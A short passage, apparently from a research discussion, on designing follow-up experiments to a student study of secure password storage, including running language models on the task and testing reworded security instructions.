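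Running one model 20 times on each version of the password task would measure how much that model depends on the instruction. One run from each of 20 models would be a closer comparison with the student experiment. Models' results on *CWEval* are not a substitute for such runs, because its tasks ask for a single function, while the students had to build a whole registration page in which password storage was one detail among many.

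Adding a third version of the password task would also test rewording. One group could receive "store the passwords securely", another "make sure that nobody who steals the database can read the passwords", and the third no security instruction. But the second instruction is more specific about the threat, so it might help people who don't know what secure storage involves. Replacing "store" with "save" would change the meaning less, but the effect would probably be far too small to detect with 20 people in each group.
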